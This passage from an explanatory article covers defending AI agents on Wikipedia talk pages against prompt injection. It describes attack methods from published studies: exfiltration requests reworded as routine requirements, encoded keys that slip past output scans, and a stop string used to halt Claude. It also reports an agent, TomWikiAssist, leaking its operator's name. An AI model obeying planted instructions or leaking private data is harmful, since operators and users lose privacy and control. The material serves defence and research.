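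Revoking talk-page access can be controversial even when the user is a person. On Wikipedia's administrative action review, a page for challenging administrators' decisions, one editor disputed a revocation that an administrator had justified by saying that an indefinitely blocked editor had little reason to discuss anything with others. The challenger considered it effectively a permanent ban. The administrator's reason seems more persuasive for an agent, which doesn't lose a place in a community when it can no longer chat. But a policy that allowed revocation for every suspected agent would also affect people mistaken for agents.

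Revoking talk-page access also leaves some routes open, such as email through the wiki. Under the blocking policy, administrators should turn off email only if the user abuses it or seems extremely likely to.

A block also applies to an account, not to the software using it. Because administrators normally leave autoblock off for bots, an agent with a web browser might be able to log out and post under a temporary account. This would be block evasion, and an administrator could block the new account too, but any private data the agent had posted would already be public.

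### Objections to revoking access

Revoking talk-page access takes away the usual way to appeal, but Wikipedia's banning policy lets editors who cannot edit their own talk page use the Unblock Ticket Request System and ask an administrator to post their appeal. For an agent, this has an advantage over a talk page because an administrator can read the text before it becomes public. The operator can also write the appeal. That makes sense for an unapproved bot, since administrators should lift the block once the bot gains approval, and the operator is the person who can answer for its future conduct.

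A more serious drawback is that editors lose the agent's answers. They learned from TomWikiAssist's replies how it chose its articles and how little its operator had supervised it. If nobody knows who runs an agent, its talk page may be the only place to ask. An administrator could leave the page open briefly for editors' questions, but this would preserve the risk, because TomWikiAssist published its operator's name in response to such a question. It would be better for the operator to answer from a separate account, though this only works if the operator is paying attention and willing to talk.

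The agent may also publish elsewhere, as TomWikiAssist did on its blog and on Moltbook. An attacker can read private data on a blog as easily as on a wiki, and Wikipedia's administrators cannot remove it there. Revocation therefore keeps leaks off the wiki more reliably than it prevents them. Stopping the agent from reading the talk page as well would protect the operator better, because a comment there could not then prompt a post on another site.

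Closing the talk page could make leaks harder to detect. Editors might notice a password in a public reply and warn the operator, but they cannot see the agent's web requests. An operator who closes the page therefore has good reason to record and restrict those requests. The chance that an editor will spot a leak is a weak reason to leave the page open, because an attacker may copy the password first.

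The strongest objection to removing only an active agent's talk-page access is that a hijacked agent can still delete a paragraph or add a false claim to an article. The agent also can't explain an unusual edit, so volunteers have to work out whether the edit was a mistake, an attack or a useful correction. An operator who wants the agent to keep editing articles should therefore read its talk page and answer messages personally. If nobody will do that, a sitewide block protects the wiki better than a talk-page restriction.

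## Defences the agent's operator can build

An operator who wants an agent to keep replying on its talk page has to expect hostile comments. Some defences try to recognise these comments so that the agent can ignore them. Others assume that recognition will sometimes fail, and limit what a hijacked agent can see and do.

### Training, warnings and delimiters

SecAlign is one method of training models to rank the operator's instructions above text from a web page. Each training example contains a document with a planted instruction and two responses, one that ignores the instruction and one that obeys it. Training rewards the model for preferring the first. A new attack may still succeed if it doesn't resemble the training examples. The operator of a commercial model usually can't do this training, but can choose a model that resists attacks well.

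Operators can add warnings and delimiters to the prompt. Spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text and tells the model never to follow instructions between them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the operator's task after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. Both take almost no effort to add, but they only add more text to the same context, so they still depend on the model to follow the right text.

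### Detectors and scans of outgoing text

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that checks incoming text before the agent reads it. Some detectors score each sentence, and the software deletes sentences that look like planted instructions. The operator can add a detector without changing the agent's model.

Detectors tend to miss attacks that don't look like instructions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated banking agent whose user asked it to pay a bill. In one version of the attack, the bill contained an explicit command to the AI assistant. A detector called PIGuard deleted most of the command, and the attack failed. In another version, the bill looked like a normal invoice but listed the attacker's account number as the payee. PIGuard deleted nothing, and the agent paid the attacker. A polite request on a talk page could get past a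 detector in the same way.

The operator can also scan what the agent is about to publish. GitHub does this for Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents on code repositories. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a separate job checks the agent's output for injection attempts, leaked secrets and malicious code before the system applies any changes. A simple scan can look for the operator's actual passwords, which rarely causes false alarms. But it misses a password that the agent has encoded, as happened in Guan's attack on Copilot, and it cannot recognise a private fact such as a medical diagnosis. A language model could look for such facts, but it could make mistakes, and an attacker could try to fool it too.

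### *The Attacker Moves Second* and later tests

Until late 2025, researchers mostly tested defences against fixed collections of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that this made weak defences look strong, because a real attacker can study a defence and change the attack. They tested 12 defences against prompt injection or jailbreaking, adapting their attacks to each one.

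The researchers used three automated methods. One used the model's internal gradients to choose words, one trained a language model to write better attacks, and one repeatedly altered the most successful attacks found so far. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. These were some of the results for prompt injection:

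| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundaries between trusted and untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the task after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect planted instructions | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects planted instructions | 71% |
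| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

MetaSecAlign had allowed only 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so the table does not rank them.

The human contestants together broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The automated attackers had large computing budgets, and those facing a detector could see its confidence score, whereas someone commenting on a talk page sees only the agent's public behaviour. The study therefore shows that a determined attacker can break these defences, but it doesn't show that an ordinary commenter would. Nasr and colleagues still considered detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

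*AutoDojo* added a test with a much weaker attacker, who did not know which defence the agent used and saw only how often each attack succeeded. A language model used this information to revise the attack over six rounds. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences in this way. These are four of the results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
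|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | Deletes suspicious sentences | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Rewrites text to remove instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Checks actions against a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% |

All four defences helped, since the adapted attack succeeded 52.4% of the time without any. But PIGuard and Protect AI also deleted text the agents needed, which cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half. On the newer DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard lowered task completion from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adapted attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

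Some low attack success rates were due more to the model than to the defence. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have appeared to work.

For a talk-page agent, the most relevant finding is that attacks succeeded more often when the user described the task less precisely. With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for two more precise kinds of task. Only four of the 57 AgentDojo tasks in the study left the action open, so the 87.5% figure is uncertain. Two of the three groups of tasks in a second benchmark showed the same pattern.

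An operator who tells an agent to "deal with new messages" gives it the kind of task most exposed to prompt injection. A narrower instruction, such as "correct dates when a comment cites a source", should make the agent safer even without other defences.

### The Framing Gap study

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested both approaches to defence, recognising attacks and limiting the agent, on the same problem. They gave an agent a secret token and asked it to summarise a web page. The agent's policy forbade it to reveal the token to the user or send it to any server except one. The attacker controlled only the web page.

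The agent chose once between finishing with a reply and sending data to a web address. The token was an invented string that unlocked nothing, and the tools only recorded what the agent tried to do. In each trial, the agent ran once on a clean page and once on a hostile one. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the token private in the clean run and leaked it in the hostile run.

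The first test used ten kinds of plainly worded attack, each tried 20 times. GPT-4o never leaked the token. GPT-4o-mini leaked it in 10.0% of trials, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, leaked it in 19.5%.

They then reworded the request to make sending the token look like a routine technical requirement, or to make the destination look like one the agent already trusted. Across seven rewordings and a plain version for comparison, GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of trials. Two rewordings worked every time, and the plain version never did. A repeat with the same settings gave 32%, so the averages are rough. Rewording also caused far more leaks in four of the other five models. The exception was Mistral 7B, which already leaked the token in 26% of trials with plain wording.

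To test how much the exact wording mattered, Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of each of the two strongest rewordings. For one rewording, the paraphrases' success rates on GPT-4o ranged from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. They calculated that an attacker who tried three of these five paraphrases would have about a 96% chance of at least one success, but this figure is based on only five texts, each tested ten times. Paraphrases of the other rewording succeeded 14% of the time on average.

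An attacker gains a lot by copying a known success, because inventing a new approach was much harder in tests. The researchers wrote 13 pages with new justifications, and none succeeded in a total of 130 trials. When they kept a page that worked and changed only the name and purpose of the field that would hold the token, four of the altered versions together succeeded in 25% of trials.

The agent's confidentiality policy made little difference. Reworded attacks succeeded in 31.9% of trials with the policy and 38.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model took the reworded instruction as part of its job, rather than being talked out of a refusal. A stricter policy, which listed forbidden actions and banned sending the token "in any form", stopped all 120 attacks. When the researchers removed that phrase and kept the list, attacks succeeded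 48.8% of the time. A broad ban is worth including in an agent's instructions, but a defence that depends on one phrase is fragile.

A separate detector did better than the agent itself. GPT-4o-mini, asked only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret, flagged all 80 hostile pages and none of the clean ones. But its instructions described this kind of attack, and the researchers did not try to fool it.

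Scanning the outgoing data was less reliable. When the hostile page asked for the token in various forms, most of them encoded, a scan for the exact token reduced leaks only from 56.7% to 50.0%. A scan that could decode those forms stopped all of these leaks, but it missed every leak that used a simple letter substitution the researchers had not prepared it for.

The researchers compared several other defences on Llama 3.1 8B:

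| Defence | Success rate of reworded attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Web page in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, with a separate input channel | 32.5% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% |
| Planner/reader split | 0% |

The differences between the top three rows may be due to chance. SecAlign was working as intended, since it blocked a standard injection in all 20 trials while the ordinary model obeyed it in all 20. It did not protect against the reworded requests.

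The two zeros follow from how the defences work. An allow-list blocks any address not on it, whatever the page contains. In the planner/reader split, only the planner had the token and only the reader saw the page. The split agent still wrote an acceptable summary in nine of ten clean runs. The paper is inconsistent about whether the planner ever leaked the token by itself. It reports no leaks in 100 trials with plain wording but later refers to one slip in 100.

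These results are a poor guide to how often current models would leak a secret. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a real agent takes many steps, so it has more chances both to notice an attack and to make a mistake. The token also had no legitimate use in the task, which made leaks unusually easy to define and block. When the researchers tried some of their attacks on the ChatGPT product, none of 48 valid trials succeeded. However, Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, used a hostile web page to make ChatGPT send a fictitious birthday to their server.

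The allow-list result does not apply to talk pages, because the wiki has to be on the list. The planner/reader result should apply, but only if the component that reads comments has no private data.

### How the planner/reader split works

Willison proposed the planner/reader split in 2023 under the name "dual LLM". The planner is a model that receives the user's request and can use tools. When it needs something from an untrusted document, it calls the reader, a second model with no tools. The software stores the reader's output under a label such as "$summary". The planner can have the software display or send "$summary" but never receives the text itself, so an instruction in that text cannot change the planner's actions.

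An attacker who can't choose the action can still change the values it uses. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding this weakness. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the reader has to extract Bob's address from some meeting notes. An instruction planted in the notes could make the reader return the attacker's address instead, and the planner would send the document there without seeing the change.

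CaMeL, the DeepMind researchers' own design, adds a record of where each value came from. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, the software tags each value with its source and who may read it, and any value computed from it inherits the tags. The software checks these tags against a policy before every tool call. In the example, the tags would show that the address came from an untrusted document, so the software could ask the user before sending anything.

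On a talk page, tagging data by its source could prevent a leak that a destination allow-list would permit. The policy could let FernBot post to the wiki but refuse any reply that includes data from a private file. Encoding the data would not help the attacker, because the encoded version would inherit the file's tag.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used computer-checked proofs to examine whether an injection against designs like these lets an attacker learn anything that the agent would not have revealed by doing its normal job. One theorem shows that an agent with a fixed plan is safe in this sense if, before the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently removes every tool an injection could misuse. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers only one tool call.

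If the software removes the tools only after the agent has read a hostile comment, the agent may already have leaked something. Waiting until just before the agent opens a secret file is also too late, because the agent may have private data in memory from earlier work.

An agent that has to reply after reading a comment cannot give up its posting tool, so it needs a different protection. The proofs also don't cover agents that choose each action as they go, such as OpenClaw's. But the proofs do support a more general rule that the planner should never give the reader a secret, because a hijacked reader's answer can depend on anything the planner has passed to it.

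### What CaMeL costs

In the *AutoDojo* tests, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues left it out of their tests on a second benchmark because it would have needed many new policies. In an earlier test on that benchmark, agents using CaMeL had completed no tasks. CaMeL was also much slower than detectors and warnings in the *ToolFence* (2026) tests.

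In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with newer models in systems where one agent assigns work to others. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that it gets smaller as models improve.

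On a separate security test, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Operators of the newest models would therefore see little benefit on a test like this, but they would gain protection against attacks that the test did not include.

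The remaining attacks all exploited messages between agents. One agent correctly treated a web page as untrusted, then pasted text from it into its instructions to another agent, which trusted those instructions completely. The researchers prevented this by sending instructions and untrusted data separately, after which no attack succeeded. An operator who splits a talk-page agent into several agents has to keep them separate too, because a comment pasted into another agent's instructions can still hijack that agent.

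Most tasks failed because CaMeL plans its actions before it reads the data. This is especially awkward on a talk page, where the requests are in comments the planner hasn't read. One solution is for the operator to write a plan in advance for each kind of request the agent should handle.

### Templates, credentials and memory

An operator can also restrict replies to fixed templates. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that only chooses from a list of prepared actions, some with blanks to fill in. A talk-page agent might have a template that thanks an editor and gives an article's old and new dates. If software allows only a date in each blank, a hijacked model can't put an address or a paragraph of private notes there. The agent becomes much less conversational and can't answer questions the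 operator didn't foresee.

Keeping credentials outside the model protects them even if an attacker fully controls the model. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) gives "don't trust agents with secrets" as a principle of GitHub's Agentic Workflows. In the default setup, the agent has no secrets and can only read from GitHub. A separate program holds the language model's key and passes on the agent's requests. To post a comment, the agent submits a structured proposal, and another job with limited permissions checks and posts it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out the rules for these proposals.

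A wiki agent could work the same way, with a small publishing program that holds the password. This would protect the password but not other private data in the agent's context. A hijacked agent could still propose a harmful edit, so the publishing program has to check each edit before posting it.

Giving the agent its own account and memory limits what it can reveal by mistake. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) warn in *Agents That Know Too Much* that data an agent saves in one session may reappear in another session with a different user, and that agents often have more access than a task needs. The operator can run the talk-page agent under its own computer account, with no access to personal files or email. Its memory should contain only information that is already public on the wiki, such as a list of its own edits. TomWikiAssist could not have revealed its operator's name if it had never had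 access to that name.

### A talk-page agent from notification to reply

FernBot, the imaginary agent from the earlier example, could combine these defences. In that example, a single model read comments, opened files and posted replies. The new version divides the work as follows:

| Component | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fetcher (ordinary program) | Notifications and public wiki pages | Pass a new comment to the reader |
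| Reader (language model) | One comment | Fill in a form |
| Planner (ordinary program) | The checked form | Start a plan that the operator wrote in advance |
| Source checker (language model) | One source and one question about it | Answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" |
| Operator | The comment, the source and the exact text of each proposed edit | Approve or reject each edit |
| Publisher (ordinary program) | Approved edits and the wiki password | Save the edits to the approved pages |

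The planner does not need a language model because the operator has already decided how to handle each kind of request. None of the components can open the operator's personal files.

Suppose an editor writes that the article on bracken gives the wrong year for the plant's first scientific description. The editor gives a different year, links to a source, and asks FernBot to copy its settings into the edit summary, supposedly so that editors can check the bot's approval.

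1. The wiki sends a notification. The fetcher ignores the heading, downloads the newest version of the page and extracts the new comment. It takes the author's name from the page history, not from the signature.
2. The reader receives the comment and fills in a form with four fields: the type of request, the article, the new year and the source. Assume that the comment has completely hijacked the reader. It still has no settings to reveal and no tool for finding them.
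3. The planner checks the form. The type must be on a short list, the article must be one that FernBot maintains, the year must be a plausible number, and the link must appear in the original comment. The form has no field for settings or free text, so the planted instruction stops here.
4. The planner starts the plan for correcting a date. The fetcher downloads the source using the exact link from the comment, so no model can add private data to the address. It refuses links to the operator's own network.
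5. The source checker reads the source and answers whether it gives the new year. It starts with an empty context and knows nothing about the operator.
6. If the answer is "yes", the planner prepares the article edit, its summary and a short reply from templates.
7. The operator checks the exact text of both edits. If the operator approves them, the publisher saves them.

FernBot would use a different plan for questions about its operator. When a reader chose "question about the operator", FernBot would reply with a link to a page where the operator had written whatever they were willing to disclose. TomWikiAssist published its operator's name in response to an ordinary question, and FernBot would answer a question like that with only this link.

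A stop string would also do less damage. It might halt the reader on one comment, but the fetcher could mark that comment as failed and continue with the next. Because each reader starts with an empty context, the string would not affect later work.

This design is untested, so it is unknown how much less useful it would make an agent. FernBot could correct dates and answer a few expected questions, but it could not discuss an article's structure or write new articles as TomWikiAssist did.

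### What still gets through

The new design does not stop false information. If the editor's source were a website that the attacker created that morning, the source checker would correctly report that the page gives the new year, and FernBot would propose adding an error to the article. An instruction hidden in the source could also make the checker answer "yes" when the page does not mention the date.

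Recording where information came from lets the software show which website the year came from, but not whether the website is right. The operator can reduce the risk of a wrong year by accepting only established sources or by requiring two independent ones. The reply should also say that FernBot found the year in the linked source, not that it has "verified" the year.

The risk grows if the operator lets the reader write free text. Suppose an editor asks FernBot to summarise a long discussion in which one commenter falsely claims that everyone agreed to delete a section. A reader that is hijacked or makes a mistake could repeat this as fact. The summary would contain no private data, so it would pass every check for leaks, but an editor who trusted it might delete the section. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar limit for agents that follow a fixed plan, where an injection can't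 add an action but can change the contents of an email the agent was already going to send.

An attacker can also waste the operator's time and money by posting hundreds of plausible requests. A daily limit on requests per account would help, although an attacker could use several accounts.

### How human approval fails

The operator's approval is the last defence against false information, but it works only if the software ties it to an exact text. Dongol gives the example of an agent that asks its user to approve a reply and then treats the approval as permission to send any one message. A planted instruction can then make the agent send private data instead of the approved reply. If the approval covers only the exact text, the agent cannot send anything else. An attacker who can time the reply might still learn whether the private data was identical to it, but this would hardly ever matter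 on a talk page.

The reviewer also has to see everything that will become public. For a wiki edit, that includes the edit summary, the full address of every link and any text that the page's styling would hide. A log of the agent's actions is a poor substitute. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues argue in their paper on Gray Swan's competition that such logs are too long and complex for people to check effectively. In that competition, an attack usually counted as a success only if it left no sign in the agent's final answer, so a reviewer who read only that answer would have missed it.

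Even a well-designed review can fail because people get tired. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, but they do not measure how often this happens. CaMeL's designers list user fatigue among its limitations. Willison adds that even experts are vulnerable, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

This problem is worse because attacks are rare. Suppose FernBot proposes 20 edits a day and one in 2,000 is harmful. The operator would see a harmful edit about once every 100 days, after approving nearly 2,000 harmless ones, and by then may be approving edits out of habit.

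The operator can save their attention for edits that need review. If a reply uses a fixed template and contains only public values that have been checked, the publisher could post it automatically. Article edits and any free text would still need the operator's approval, and the software should highlight values that came from strangers. Proposed edits should wait while the operator is away, because if the system approved them automatically after a delay, an attacker could succeed by posting at night.

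## Defences the wiki can apply

A wiki's editors cannot see whether an operator has kept private files away from an agent or reads its replies before they go out. They see only the account and its edits. Most of their controls exist to protect the wiki's content, and some also help the operator or other agents that read the same pages. An agent would meet them in roughly this order:

| Control | Whom it mainly protects | How an undisclosed agent can avoid it |
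|---|---|---|
| Bot approval and disclosure | The wiki | Never apply, and pose as a person |
| Account permissions and rate limits | The wiki | Wait a few days and edit slowly |
| Edit filters | The wiki, the operator and other agents | Use wording that no filter matches |
| Patrolling | The wiki | Make small edits that look human |
| Blocks | The wiki | Open a new account |
| Removal of talk-page and email access | The operator | Open a new account |
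| Hiding leaked text | The operator | Does not apply, since editors can hide any account's text |

### Bot approval and disclosure

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot must be harmless and useful, have approval, use a separate account and have a responsible operator. The Bot Approvals Group, a volunteer committee, handles approval requests. The operator describes the task, and the group usually allows a short trial before it decides.

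Editors have disagreed about whether these rules suit AI agents. In a discussion that began in February 2026, some argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents, according to The Wikipedian. Others pointed out that an agent can cause concern without editing at high speed or volume. The policy's wording supports the first group, because it covers automated editing whether it is fully automatic, faster than a person's or only an aid to a human editor. A slow agent therefore needs approval too, although one that has not requested it is difficult to notice.

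A trial is also a weaker test for an agent than for an ordinary bot. A link-repair bot runs the same code whatever people write on its talk page. An agent might make 50 good trial edits and then, on the 51st, follow instructions in a hostile comment. The group could reduce this risk to both the operator and the wiki by asking what the agent reads, what private data it can reach, who checks its replies and how someone can stop it.

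Disclosure gives editors a person to contact, but it can also help an attacker. TomWikiAssist's user page named Claude as its model, and the stop string worked only on Claude. An operator could publish a contact address and a task description but give the model's name only to the approvals group.

Disclosure also puts honest agents at the greatest disadvantage, because an unapproved agent that identifies itself faces a block. ForkLog quoted a comment that editors had been lucky that TomWikiAssist was open, because other agents have reason to hide.

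### Current rules on AI-written text

On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia editors broadened the guideline on writing articles with large language models. It now forbids using a model to generate or rewrite the content of any article, with two exceptions. More than 40 editors discussed the change and most supported it, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby and had blocked TomWikiAssist earlier that month, proposed the change.

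The first exception originally let editors use a model to suggest "refinements" to their own writing. Within a week, editors narrowed this to "basic copyedits", the wording in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). A person must review the suggestions, and the model may not add content of its own. The second exception lets editors use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under a separate guideline.

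According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, as it stood in June 2026, the copyediting exception covers only spelling, punctuation, simple formatting and minor changes of style, such as splitting an overlong sentence. Anything that requires real rephrasing counts as rewriting.

The rules on talk-page comments are less clear. Under the same information page, editors should not have a model write their comments, though they may use one to check grammar or translate unfamiliar words. Other editors may strike out or collapse an obviously generated comment, and repeated misuse can lead to a block or ban. But the page is not a policy or guideline, and its introduction only "strongly" discourages undisclosed AI-written comments. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students and academics edit Wikipedia, described the use of generative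 AI in talk-page discussions as prohibited.

Either reading is a problem for a conversational agent, which generates every comment it posts. The redesigned FernBot is easier to justify, because its operator writes the reply templates and approves each edit. The approvals group would still have to decide whether FernBot's date corrections were acceptable.

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told AFP that agents could alert editors to niche news that people would otherwise miss, but could not edit directly because "you can’t really trust it enough" (*Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). An agent could send these alerts with permission to post on talk pages but not to read the replies.

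### Account permissions and rate limits

New accounts on the English Wikipedia cannot create articles directly or edit semi-protected pages until they are four days old and have made ten edits. The software also limits how many edits an account can save in a short time. These limits slow down vandals, but an agent can wait four days, and it can publish a password in a single edit.

Semi-protection could be more useful on the agent's own talk page. If an administrator applied it there, temporary and new accounts could no longer comment, so an attacker would have to prepare an account in advance. This would protect the operator and reduce hostile comments. But it would also stop newcomers from reporting the agent's mistakes there, so the operator would need to offer them another page.

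Approved bots can receive a "bot" flag, which raises some of their limits and hides their edits from the default list of recent changes. Patrollers then don't have to look through thousands of routine edits. Hiding the edits of an agent that talks to strangers is a disadvantage, because fewer people would see a strange edit or a leak. The approvals group can approve a task without granting the flag.

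### What edit filters can catch

An edit filter is a rule that the wiki's software applies to each edit before saving it. It can check the new text, the edit summary, the page and the account's age, then log the edit, tag it for patrollers, show a warning or refuse to save it. Unlike bot approval, filters also apply to agents that pretend to be people.

Filters are good at finding text with a fixed format. Many API keys start with a known prefix followed by a set number of letters and digits, so one pattern can match every key of that type. A small wiki written by AI agents already rejects edits that contain text in common key formats. In the earlier example, such a filter could have stopped FernBot from publishing its API key on a talk page, but not the folder path containing its operator's surname.

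Filters can also look for styling that makes text invisible, which protects other agents that might read the page. Hidden wikitext comments are harder to judge, since editors use them to leave each other legitimate notes. A filter could tag these comments on talk pages and leave the decision to a patroller.

The limits follow from matching patterns instead of meaning:

| Text in the edit | Can a filter catch it? |
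|---|---|
| API key in a common format | Yes |
| Password chosen by a person | Only if the filter contains the password, which would expose it to filter managers |
| Key that the agent has encoded or spelled out in words | Rarely |
| Private fact in the agent's own words | No |
| Passage hidden by styling | Usually |
| Well-known injection phrase | Yes, along with harmless discussions of injection |
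| Polite request for configuration details | No |

False alarms limit how broad a filter can be. On a wiki with 100,000 edits a day, a filter that wrongly matched one edit in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms daily. Editors therefore usually run a new filter in logging mode before they let it block edits.

Warnings work less well on agents than on people. A filter that warns will normally save the edit if the user submits it again, and an agent may treat the warning as a technical error and retry. A filter for credentials should therefore refuse the edit. It should also be private, because the software keeps a copy of the refused text in the filter's log, and any credentials in that text would be exposed if the public could read the log's details.

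Administrators could also use filters to enforce the terms of an agent's approval. A filter could block any edit by FernBot outside the articles it maintains and its own talk page. The filter would run on the wiki's servers, so a hijacked agent could not turn it off, and it would still work if the operator had misconfigured the agent.

### Patrolling

Patrollers can recognise things that filters cannot, such as a reply that mentions someone's salary. They can also remove a hostile comment, but an agent triggered by a notification may already have read it. Collapsing or striking out a comment, which the information page allows for AI-written ones, changes how it looks to people but leaves the text in the page's source, where the next agent to fetch the page will find it. To protect other agents, an editor has to delete the comment from the live page, and even then an agent that reads old versions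 can find it.

Finding undisclosed agents is harder. Wiki Education's staff noticed AI-written text by signs such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. They also found that Pangram, a commercial detector, was highly accurate on Wikipedia text. Such a detector identifies AI writing but does not show whether a person pasted it in or an agent saved it. It also has almost no text to analyse when an agent changes only a date or a number.

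The March guideline warns that some people write like language models, and it requires more than stylistic signs before anyone is sanctioned. Removing text is easier, because the information page lets editors who are reasonably certain that a model wrote a passage act without identifying each error in it. Anyone who wants to restore the passage has to show that it meets the rules. Patrollers therefore don't have to check every sentence of text that an agent can write in seconds.

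### Blocks, talk-page access and email

A block mainly protects articles. It immediately stops the account from editing them, and editors can apply it without first finding out whether an attacker has hijacked the agent or the agent is making its own mistakes. But an operator can register another account, and residential proxies, as used in HermeneuticMind's case, make it harder to link the two accounts.

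Removing a blocked agent's talk-page access protects the operator more than the wiki. An administrator who does this should leave a note explaining how the operator can appeal, since the agent can no longer pass on questions.

Turning off email stops the account from sending messages through the wiki but not from receiving them. An agent connected to the mailbox could still act on a hostile email from another user. Only the operator can prevent that, by disconnecting the mailbox or switching off email from other users in the account's preferences.

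### Hiding leaked text

If private data reaches a page, an administrator can use revision deletion to hide an old version's text or edit summary from everyone except administrators. Suppression hides it from administrators as well. Only a small group of trusted users, called oversighters, can suppress material, and this is the usual remedy for personal information that was never public.

Each saved version contains the whole page, so text deleted from the current version remains in the page history. If an agent posts an address and 40 more edits follow before someone deletes it, someone also has to hide every earlier version that contains the address. On a busy talk page, this hides other people's comments from the history too, and deleting the address quickly reduces the number of versions affected.

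An editor who finds a leak should report it privately, because a message on a public noticeboard would lead more readers to the data while it was still visible. The operator should first cancel any leaked password or key, since someone may already have copied it.

### Stop strings

The stop string on TomWikiAssist's talk page came from Anthropic. A 2025 version of the company's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers the string to test how their software behaved when Claude refused to continue. Anthropic never meant it as a way for strangers to switch off an agent.

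A block does not stop an agent from running, and an editor may have no way to contact its operator, but the string let an editor halt an unapproved agent with a single comment, as happened in the first attempt on TomWikiAssist. It could also reveal that a suspicious account ran on Claude. Site owners outside Wikipedia had similar motives. Aphyr, a blogger receiving large amounts of AI-generated spam, added the string to every page of the blog.

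The string's effect depended heavily on the agent's setup. In Aphyr's tests, Claude ignored the string in HTML headers and ordinary paragraphs and stopped only when it appeared inside code formatting. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page instead of the live one, so a newly posted string might have no effect for some time. An agent running on another company's model would not react, and TomWikiAssist's operator filtered the string out.

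The strongest argument against stop strings is that anyone can post them. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, warns that users could evade an AI system's checks on their conduct by making it refuse. On a wiki, a vandal could add the string to a bad edit to stop an approved patrol agent running on Claude from reviewing it. A string in an article could also interrupt readers who had asked Claude about the subject. Gizmodo quoted the agent's complaint that the string was "a direct attempt to manipulate my responses". This was technically fair, because the editor was using untrusted text to control an agent, which is the same weakness that an attacker exploits.

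The failure is also hard for an operator to diagnose. According to Anthropic's documentation, a refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. This helps explain why TomWikiAssist's failures took twelve hours to trace.

The technique no longer works, as Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* contains no test string, and it advises developers to clear the context automatically and retry refused requests on another Claude model. An agent set up this way would recover from many refusals by itself, so another trigger phrase is unlikely to replace the old one.

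An ordinary stop switch would serve editors better. AutoWikiBrowser, a program for making repetitive edits, stops when its user receives a talk-page message. An agent's software could check a wiki page before each run and refuse to start if an administrator had written "stop" there. The check would not involve the model, and protecting the page would prevent vandals from triggering the switch. The approvals group could require such a switch from every agent it approves. Editors would still have to rely on blocks for agents that hide what they are.

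### The Wikimedia Foundation's October 2026 findings

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, published an investigation into AI agents on its sites. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, wrote that the Foundation had found unapproved activity by agents it believed OpenAI operated. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that OpenAI did not respond to questions from The Record.

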